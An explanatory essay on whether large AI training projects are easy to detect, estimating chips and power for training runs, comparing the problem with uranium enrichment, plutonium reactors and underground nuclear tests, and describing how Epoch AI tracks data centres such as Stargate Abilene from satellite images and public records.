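# Do AI projects become easier to detect as they grow?

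## What it means for an AI project to be detectable

Developers create a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it does well on its training data. The chips are housed in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy electrical connections and cooling equipment. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Frontier developers, those with the most capable systems at a given date, have used far more compute almost every year. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010.

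Many analysts conclude from this growth that an AI project large enough to be dangerous is too large to hide. Shavit (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observing that the largest training runs leave "a large physical and logistical footprint" and that the organisations behind them are generally sizeable. Ben Cottier and Yafah Edelman later went further in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published by the research group Epoch AI, judging a gigawatt-scale data centre substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

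Several kinds of policy depend on this conclusion. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests that regulators could look for developers who fail to notify by mapping large clusters of chips, using satellite images and energy data as a last resort. Treaty proposals rely more on outside observation because a suspected state may refuse inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. More thorough checks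 may require new or modified chips, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates low-tech methods as critical if states need verification soon.

### Why observers watch chips

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rate how easily an outsider can detect each, giving compute a high rating, talent a medium one, and data and algorithms low ones. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. A chip sits in one place, serves a limited number of users at once and turns electricity into heat. The supply chain is also narrow, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than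 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an authority could keep track of them without policing ordinary computers.

This only ranks compute against the other inputs. Chips are easier to observe than algorithms, but an observer could still miss a particular cluster of them. Sastry and colleagues expect satellite images to miss some sites, and they add that finding a data centre does not show which models are inside it.

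### Signatures, detection and attribution

A signature is anything a project gives off or leaves behind that an outsider can observe. A footprint is the project's physical size: its chips, megawatts, buildings and people. The signatures that come up most often differ in what an observer can learn from them:

- Power demand gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site can do.
- Cooling equipment and waste heat give away the location of a site, since large chillers have to stand outdoors.
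- Chip purchases show how much computing capacity a company or country has acquired, though not where the chips run.
- Hiring and staff can show that a project exists and what it is for, which an insider can report and a power meter cannot.
- Network traffic between chips helps to show what kind of work they are doing, but usually only to someone with access to the site or its operator's records.

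Detection means learning that a site or project exists. It often leaves open the question of attribution, which is who uses a detected site and what they do there. For example, Epoch AI, which keeps a list of record-holding data centres, names the company SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a site that opened in 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic as its user. An analyst could not work that out from even a perfect photograph of the building. Because customers can rent chips remotely, a supercomputer's users may also be in a different country from the machine, as Pilz and colleagues note. Establishing what the users are doing is harder still. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

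A detection threshold is the size below which a given method usually misses a site or event. Each method has its own threshold, so the same project can be above one and below another. Shavit proposed special firmware that would log the activity of AI chips for inspectors, but hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use without the necessary security features, and a developer could also train less efficiently on ordinary hardware. The system could therefore reliably detect only runs too large for those unmonitored chips. Energy monitoring has a threshold too, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and they treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

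### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that large AI projects cannot be hidden runs together three questions:

1. At one date, are bigger projects easier to see than smaller ones?
2. Does the footprint of the frontier project grow over time?
3. Does the footprint needed for a given capability grow or shrink over time?

A gigawatt site can stand out more than a ten-megawatt one, and the record site can keep growing, while a project that reproduces last year's best model keeps getting smaller. Which of these matters depends on the purpose of the monitoring regime (a law, treaty or deterrence arrangement that works only if someone notices violations). If the purpose is to watch whoever leads the field, the leader's footprint has to stay large. If the purpose is to stop anyone from reaching some dangerous capability, the footprint of a project that could reach it has to stay above the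 detection threshold for as long as the ban lasts. Sastry and colleagues concede that progress in hardware and software will erode many controls based on compute, because it reduces the hardware needed to reach any fixed level of capability.

Even comparing large and small projects at one date is hard, because nobody has a list of the projects that went unseen. Pilz and colleagues come closest to a test, though that wasn't their aim. They searched public sources for AI supercomputers and compared what they found with estimates of total chip production. They had found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. This fits the idea that larger projects are more visible. But the comparison is loose, because one figure counts capacity and the other counts systems, and because the researchers used a list of notable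 AI models as a source, which made the systems behind well-known models more likely to be included. Their data also comes mostly from what owners chose to announce. Chinese owners, for example, stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny.

Larger sites are also easier to detect because there are fewer of them to check. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity existed in 2023. An analyst can check each of them individually. A list of every ten-megawatt site would be far longer, and most entries would have nothing to do with AI.

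### From operations to megawatts

Simple arithmetic connects a training run to its footprint. Erben and colleagues give training compute as the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the duration of the run, times utilisation. Turned round, with power added, this becomes:

chips = operations / (run time × speed per chip × utilisation)

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

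Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range. Analysts commonly measure chip speed against the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs close to 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI training. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, one H100e is the peak performance of one H100.

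A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for very large runs in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, would need roughly 32,000 H100 chips if it lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. This assumes 40% utilisation, at which an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the whole run. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 42 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American households.

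The formula can be checked against a training run whose details are public. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives a training time of 67 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report for leading models.

The table varies one assumption at a time, starting from the 90-day case.

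| Operations | Run time | Utilisation | H100 chips | Power at 1.3 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 90 days | 40% | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 10^27 | 90 days | 40% | 320,000 | 420 MW |
| 10^25 | 90 days | 40% | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 90 days | 20% | 64,000 | 84 MW |
| 10^26 | 90 days | 60% | 21,000 | 28 MW |
| 10^26 | 1 year | 40% | 7,900 | 10 MW |

The figure of 1.3 kW per chip is on the low side because it leaves out storage, cooling and the network between servers. It comes from the 10.2 kW that Nvidia specifies for a server with eight H100s. Pilz and colleagues start from the H100's rated power of 700 watts, multiply by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and then by about 1.1 for cooling and electrical losses. That gives nearly 1.6 kW per chip and about 50 MW for the 90-day run. Epoch AI uses a total factor of 2.44, based on a newer Nvidia system, which would bring the run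 to about 55 MW. All of these figures are for peak power.

If chips, run time and utilisation stay the same, a project's power use rises in proportion to the number of operations it performs. This is the strongest support for the idea that larger projects are easier to detect. But the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations corresponds to a load of only about 4 MW, a small fraction of the capacity of the largest data centres, so a project can reach a legal threshold well before its power use makes it easy to detect.

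A training run needs less power if it is spread over more time. Stretched over a year, the 10^26 run needs about 10 MW instead of 42, but its total energy use stays at about 90 gigawatt-hours. An observer would therefore see a smaller peak demand but the same consumption over the year. The delay also puts the developer behind. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a run that takes twelve months finishes well behind them in scale, and Erben and colleagues cite the view that training runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year. A project that is not trying to lead may be able to accept the delay.

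An outside observer has to run the formula backwards, which makes the estimate uncertain. Suppose the observer knows only that a site draws 42 MW. If the site holds H100s at 1.3 kW each and spends a full year on training, it could perform anything from 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations, depending on utilisation alone. The figure would be lower if the site served users for part of the year, and higher if it used newer chips.

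A training run is also different from the site that hosts it. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas has about a million H100e, according to Epoch AI, so the whole site could finish the 10^26 run in under three days, and 3% of it could finish in 90 days. A satellite analyst could easily find Abilene but would learn nothing about the run. A project is also more than a single run, because developers need chips for experiments and for serving the public, which can take more compute than training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, though, and a covert project with no customers could do without most of the compute for serving.

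Finally, the terms of the formula change from year to year. The number of operations in the largest runs has grown faster than chips have improved, so the leading sites need more power. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power record for a single data centre doubles every ten months. But a run with a fixed number of operations needs less power each year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so the 42 MW run would need roughly 21 MW two years later. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for the same capability, which shrinks the footprint further.

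*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such gains. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets more capability from the same spending, so those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first. A monitor who watches only sites above a fixed number of megawatts could therefore keep detecting the leaders for years, while missing smaller projects that had gained the capabilities the leaders had at the start.

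## Nuclear comparisons: uranium enrichment and underground tests

Nuclear monitors faced the same problem decades ago. Making a uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, and in the 1940s enrichment took some of the largest buildings and heaviest electrical loads in the world. By the 1960s, engineers could do the same work in a small building with a modest power supply. Underground bomb tests, however, have become easier to detect, because a test of a given size shakes the ground about as much today as it did in 1963 while seismic instruments have improved.

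### Measuring enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, and bomb designers prefer more than 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. It does this with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at relatively low temperatures.

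Engineers measure the sorting in separative work units (SWU). An SWU is not a unit of energy: it measures how much sorting a plant does, whatever machine it uses. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp give the formula in an article for Physics Today (2008):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

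The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, uses the example of one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235, with 0.3% left in the waste. Making it takes 232 kg of natural uranium and 202 separative work units (SWU). An implosion bomb needs about 25 kg, so making enough for one bomb a year takes about 5,000 SWU, while a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant that supplies one bomb a year can therefore be a thirtieth of the size of one that supplies a single civilian reactor, which counts against the idea that a dangerous programme has to be big.

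### Diffusion plants and centrifuge plants

The wartime American programme used gaseous diffusion, in which a compressor pushes the gas against a barrier with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules, which move about 0.4% faster on average, get through slightly more often. The gas then has to be cooled and compressed again before the next barrier, and most of the compression energy becomes waste heat. A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a tall cylinder so that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. It separates far more in one pass than a barrier does, and it does not have to keep recompressing the gas.

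Published figures for diffusion's electricity use agree closely. *Enrichment processes*, an early-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 2,300–3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. Italy's energy research agency, ENEA (2007), gives 2,400–2,500, and the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500. The centrifuge figure depends on the machine. The World Nuclear Association puts modern plants at 40–50 kWh and ENEA at 50–60, but SIPRI gives 100–300, and Holdren gives 100–150 even for modern machines. The usual figure of 50 looks right for a good commercial plant, but a country building its first plant would probably use more electricity per SWU.

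Producing 5,000 SWU a year by diffusion, at 2,400 kWh per SWU, takes 12 million kWh, an average draw of 1,400 kilowatts. Centrifuges using 50 kWh per SWU need 250,000 kWh, an average of about 29 kilowatts, which is what two dozen American homes draw. Even at 300 kWh per SWU, the centrifuge plant would draw only 170 kilowatts.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,300–3,000 kWh | 40–60 kWh (modern), 100–300 kWh (1980s estimates) |
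| Average power for 5,000 SWU a year | 1.3–1.7 MW | 23–34 kW (modern), 57–170 kW (1980s estimates) |
| Most that one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 | 1.004 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Stages needed for weapons-grade uranium | more than 3,500 | 30–40 |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 W | 160 W |

No known weapons programme ran a diffusion plant anywhere near as small as 1.4 MW, mainly because of the number of stages required. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 has to rise from about 1 in 140 to about 13 to 1. At a factor of 1.004 per stage, that takes some 1,900 stages in series even if the plant never draws off any product, and a working plant needs roughly twice as many. The SIPRI chapter gives a figure of more than 3,500 stages, and at least a year for the whole chain to reach steady operation. Making less uranium does not shorten the chain, so a plant sized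 for one bomb a year would still need 3,500 leak-proof sets of barrier, cooler and compressor, each running on about 400 watts, roughly the power of a food mixer. The single large stage in the SIPRI example does more than twice the work of that entire plant.

Governments also wanted far more than one bomb a year, so they built large plants. According to Kemp, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 12,000 staff at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. France's Georges Besse plant had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, which would have required about 3 gigawatts at 2,400 kWh per SWU. That is consistent with the three to four reactors reported for the plant in La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*.

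Centrifuge plants have no such minimum size, because a builder can start with a few dozen machines and add more. In the same passage, Kemp describes a 1960s-generation plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the capacity of the European company Urenco's machines has since risen from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100.

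Satellites can detect diffusion plants by their heat. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which had about 4,000 stages in three buildings covering 37 hectares. He calculated that the roofs would be at least 5–6 °C warmer than the surrounding air even in summer, and usually 10–15 °C or more. All three buildings stood out in two Landsat images, from 1991 and 1994, although wind blurred the earlier one. He judged that in clear weather an analyst could very likely tell whether a large diffusion plant was running, but that thermal images were not enough to verify a treaty on their own. The smallest such plant, at Lanzhou in China, covered about six pixels and was barely visible.

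Larger diffusion plants were therefore easier to see. But Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant of the same capacity has about a tenth of the roof area and power use, so it would fill at most one Landsat-5 pixel. Wood, Glaser and Kemp compare its power per square metre to that of a food-service building and conclude that infrared images cannot reveal it. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a nuclear policy blog, could still point to the warm halls of a Chinese diffusion plant in Landsat images, but every operating enrichment plant now uses centrifuges, according to the World Nuclear Association.

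Centrifuge programmes use more power as they grow, but they start from so little that the increase hardly helps an observer. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the bombing of June 2025 at 60,000–100,000 SWU a year, from 20,000 or more machines. At 100–300 kWh per SWU, producing 100,000 SWU a year would take about 1 to 3.5 MW, spread over several sites. With that much power, a diffusion plant could enrich enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, while Iran's centrifuges could enrich enough for twelve or more.

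### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had copied Urenco's designs for Pakistan. The programme stayed secret for 15 years. In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly named a site at Natanz, where work had started only a year or two earlier. Once analysts knew where to look, they found the excavation in commercial satellite pictures. In February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants.

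Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, then visited and found enrichment experiments that Iran had not declared and traces of highly enriched uranium that pointed to foreign equipment, according to the Physics Today article. Iran ran its first complete chain of 164 centrifuges only in April 2006. The exposure came very late in the programme, but still several years before Iran could have made enough uranium for a bomb at Natanz.

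Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, took less time to become public. On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the site and accused Iran of building it in secret for years. Iran said construction began in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work resuming in 2006, so the announcement came two or three years after building began and before any centrifuge ran there. The three governments never published all their evidence. The public record consists of satellite images of the construction and officials' references to intelligence.

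With first-generation machines each doing about 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, Fordow would have drawn roughly 100 kilowatts at most. Neither its heat nor its emissions revealed it. People and construction work exposed both plants, and neither of those signatures depends much on a plant's enrichment capacity.

### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that export controls and detection no longer work against centrifuges. Basic centrifuge technology has hardly changed since the 1960s, while the industrial skills of ordinary states have grown, so nearly all of them can now build a centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. By Kemp's count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he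 said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought running a research programme was still hard, and named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions. He recommended that governments address the reasons states want bombs, such as insecurity and prestige. According to Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the technology or change the motives. Jenkins thought Kemp's conclusion deserved a substantial debate.

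One reply is that buying parts abroad can expose a programme, because suppliers, shippers and middlemen may talk or come under surveillance. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all relied on foreign designs or parts. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. These cases are good evidence about states that buy abroad, but much weaker evidence about a state that makes everything itself, which is the case Kemp was worried about. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many future programmes will do without outside help. Most recent programmes have had such help, and one that works alone takes longer, so its staff have more years in which to make mistakes or defect.

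Environmental sampling works very well inside a site but poorly from far away. Inspectors found uranium traces in swabs from Natanz, and samples from Iraq after the 1991 war helped expose a weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed, even though part of it was on sites they had visited. But a centrifuge plant runs mostly below atmospheric pressure and leaks very little. Wood, Glaser and Kemp concluded that nobody could detect its emissions from more than a few kilometres away, which doesn't help an observer who does not already know where the plant is. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (2008), Kemp proposed looking for the conversion plants that make the feed gas, since these may release more. He reviewed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) and found that nobody had deployed a robust system.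 He expected countermeasures to limit any future one.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA works. States declare the location and amount of their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. To find secret sites, the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services and its own analysis. Before the 1990s the system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes it easier for the IAEA to visit undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure of the system with the Protocol in place, and even under the weaker system every secret weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

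That record is real, but it can only include the failures that someone discovered. The Protocol also works only where a state accepts it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in early 2006, around the time work resumed at Fordow. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* similarly concludes that inspectors can verify declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared production is a separate, harder problem.

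Material accounting, the model for proposals to account for AI chips, is another way to detect covert enrichment. Each kilogram of weapons-grade product requires 232 kg of natural uranium, an amount that depends only on the uranium-235 concentrations, so a better centrifuge does not reduce it. Wood, Glaser and Kemp therefore suggested tracking uranium hexafluoride from the conversion plant onwards, which would make it harder to feed a covert enrichment plant. But 25 kg of product needs about 5.8 tonnes of feed, and a standard transport cylinder holds 8.4 tonnes of uranium, so monitors would have to notice a single missing cylinder or a covert conversion plant.

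### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States later joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

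*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the IAEA said it still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In the terms used for AI projects, the IAEA has detected the plant, because Iran announced it, but does not know exactly where it is.

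Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is also unaccounted for. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter, and that four Western governments complained that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. Holdren cites leaked IAEA figures of 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes. Reaching 60% takes about 97% of the separative work needed to reach 93%, so a plant that completed the enrichment could be much smaller than the one in the example above.

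*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports Ambassador Reza Najafi's argument that the attacks caused the disruption to inspections, so blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Whoever is to blame, the bombing ended both the enrichment and inspectors' access to this stock, which they had measured before the war and can no longer account for.

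### Underground tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock, and seismic stations thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists relate the magnitude of these waves to the explosion's yield, measured in kilotons of TNT. For hard, stable rock a common version is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton underground test produces a seismic magnitude of about 4.5, a ten-kiloton test 5.2, and a hundred-kiloton test nearly 6. The formula gives a yield of about a third of a kiloton for North Korea's first test, in 2006, which had a magnitude of 4.1, and about 160 kilotons for its 2017 test, which had a magnitude of 6.1. Both figures are within the range of other estimates, most of which put the first test below one kiloton and the 2017 test above a hundred. Underground tests therefore fit the premise that larger projects are easier to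 detect, and the relation has not weakened with time.

Converting seismic magnitude into explosive yield requires calibration for the test site. In Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, a widely used formula for magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(yield in kilotons). A 150-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan would register at about 6.1, and an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at roughly 460 kilotons. This mattered because the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s, while many seismologists thought the tests complied. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Converting a data centre's megawatts into training operations presents the same kind of problem.

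Detecting a seismic wave is also easier than identifying its cause. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Inspections would settle doubtful cases but also give each side a chance to spy. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than seismological findings. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

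Lowering the detection threshold makes it harder to tell explosions from earthquakes, because smaller earthquakes are more common. The world has more than a thousand earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 6, and about ten times as many for each unit of magnitude below that. Seismologists have learned to distinguish explosions by the mix of waves they produce, and an international network of about 300 stations records seismic waves, sound and airborne particles. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, but it does not always escape. Stations detected it after North Korea's 2006 test but not after the larger one in 2009.

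The network's designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. In practice it detects seismic events of about magnitude 3.5 to 4 over most of the world. In hard rock that corresponds to an explosion of 50–250 tons, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons. A tester can muffle the signal, so somewhat larger explosions might escape notice. The network serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would allow on-site inspections but has never entered into force.

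### Signatures fixed by physics and signatures set by technology

No improvement in bomb design can make a ten-kiloton test release less than ten kilotons of energy. Making plutonium in a reactor also produces heat that better engineering can't eliminate. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb takes about 22 MW of heat for a year. The reactor has to release that heat, and Zhang and von Hippel (2000) argued in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* that satellites could see both the vapour from a large reactor's cooling towers and the warm water it discharges.

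The electricity needed for enrichment was never a constant of this kind. The thermodynamic minimum for separating isotopes is only around 0.01 kWh per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, while good centrifuges use about 10,000 kWh. Diffusion plants were visible because the best method of the 1940s was extremely wasteful of electricity. Even a quantity that physics does fix can be hard to see, such as the 5.8 tonnes of uranium feed needed for each bomb.

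AI's main signatures are much more like an enrichment plant's electricity use than the shaking from an underground test. Chips inevitably turn their power into heat, but nobody has found a law that fixes how much power a given capability requires. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40% a year. At that rate, chips alone would take about 12 years to match the fiftyfold electricity saving from replacing diffusion with centrifuges. Better training methods shorten that time.

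The comparison with enrichment is limited because Kemp's case depends on nearly any state being able to make its own centrifuges, while almost no state can make its own advanced AI chips. As long as that lasts, supply controls have a better chance of working in AI than in enrichment.

The other reason is that a bomb is a fixed target. A programme with 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium has enough for one, however much its rivals have, so centrifuges let it stay small. But an AI developer that wants to lead has to outdo whatever its rivals build next. Only an AI project that stops at a particular dangerous capability has a fixed target, as a state with centrifuges does.

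## Gigawatt data centres seen from satellites and public records

The leading developers' data centres are the best evidence for the claim that nobody can hide a large AI project. Epoch AI has located 99 AI data centres, mostly from public sources, and estimated the power and computing capacity of each. Much of this was possible because the owners were usually willing to talk about what they were building.

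### Finding a site and recognising it

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers usually start with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts, then turn to satellite images once they have a rough location. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They scanned images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

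Satellite images occasionally reveal a data centre before other evidence does. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres, but only because they were already searching that park. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site, but that finding a data centre from scratch may not be feasible because the buildings look too generic. Recent high-resolution images also cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which discourages speculative searches. Automated searching is still mostly an idea.

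Warehouses and factories can be as large as a data hall, so analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment appears as rows of boxes with fans on top, beside the buildings or on the roof. The generators are narrow boxes without fans, lined up along the walls. A warehouse of the same size usually has only trucks and loading bays around its edges. Any of the three features can be missing from an image, though. For example, Chinese substations are often inside buildings, and some chillers are indoors.

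### Estimating power from cooling fans

Analysts date the construction using free images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. Each pixel is ten metres across, so the images show cleared land and new roofs but not individual chillers. To see the chillers, Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, in which an analyst can count the fans.

Fans are informative because a site has to remove the heat from its computers. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

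IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

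At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

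Most estimates probably won't match that well. Images don't show how hard the cooling equipment is running, and manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact at the two sites where it learned the actual cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But Epoch AI had used those reference values to tune the model, so this is a weaker test than it seems. It thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value is usually between about 70 and 140 MW.

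Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers applied the formula for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

Converting megawatts into chips adds more uncertainty, because outsiders can't see the chips. Unless the owner has said which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers the type from the owner, the date and its own estimates of chip sales, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

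### Stargate Abilene, from cleared land to a million H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the evidence for each stage of construction at the Texas site, which has eight similar buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 June 2025 | Chillers in place at Building 1; Oracle has started delivering Nvidia servers | 0 | 0 |
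| 26 September 2025 | Cars neatly parked at Building 1, construction trucks still at Building 2 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2's completion date in a state filing, consistent with images | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March; in April Oracle reported 200 MW running | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six buildings with 618 MW | 618 MW | 764,000 |
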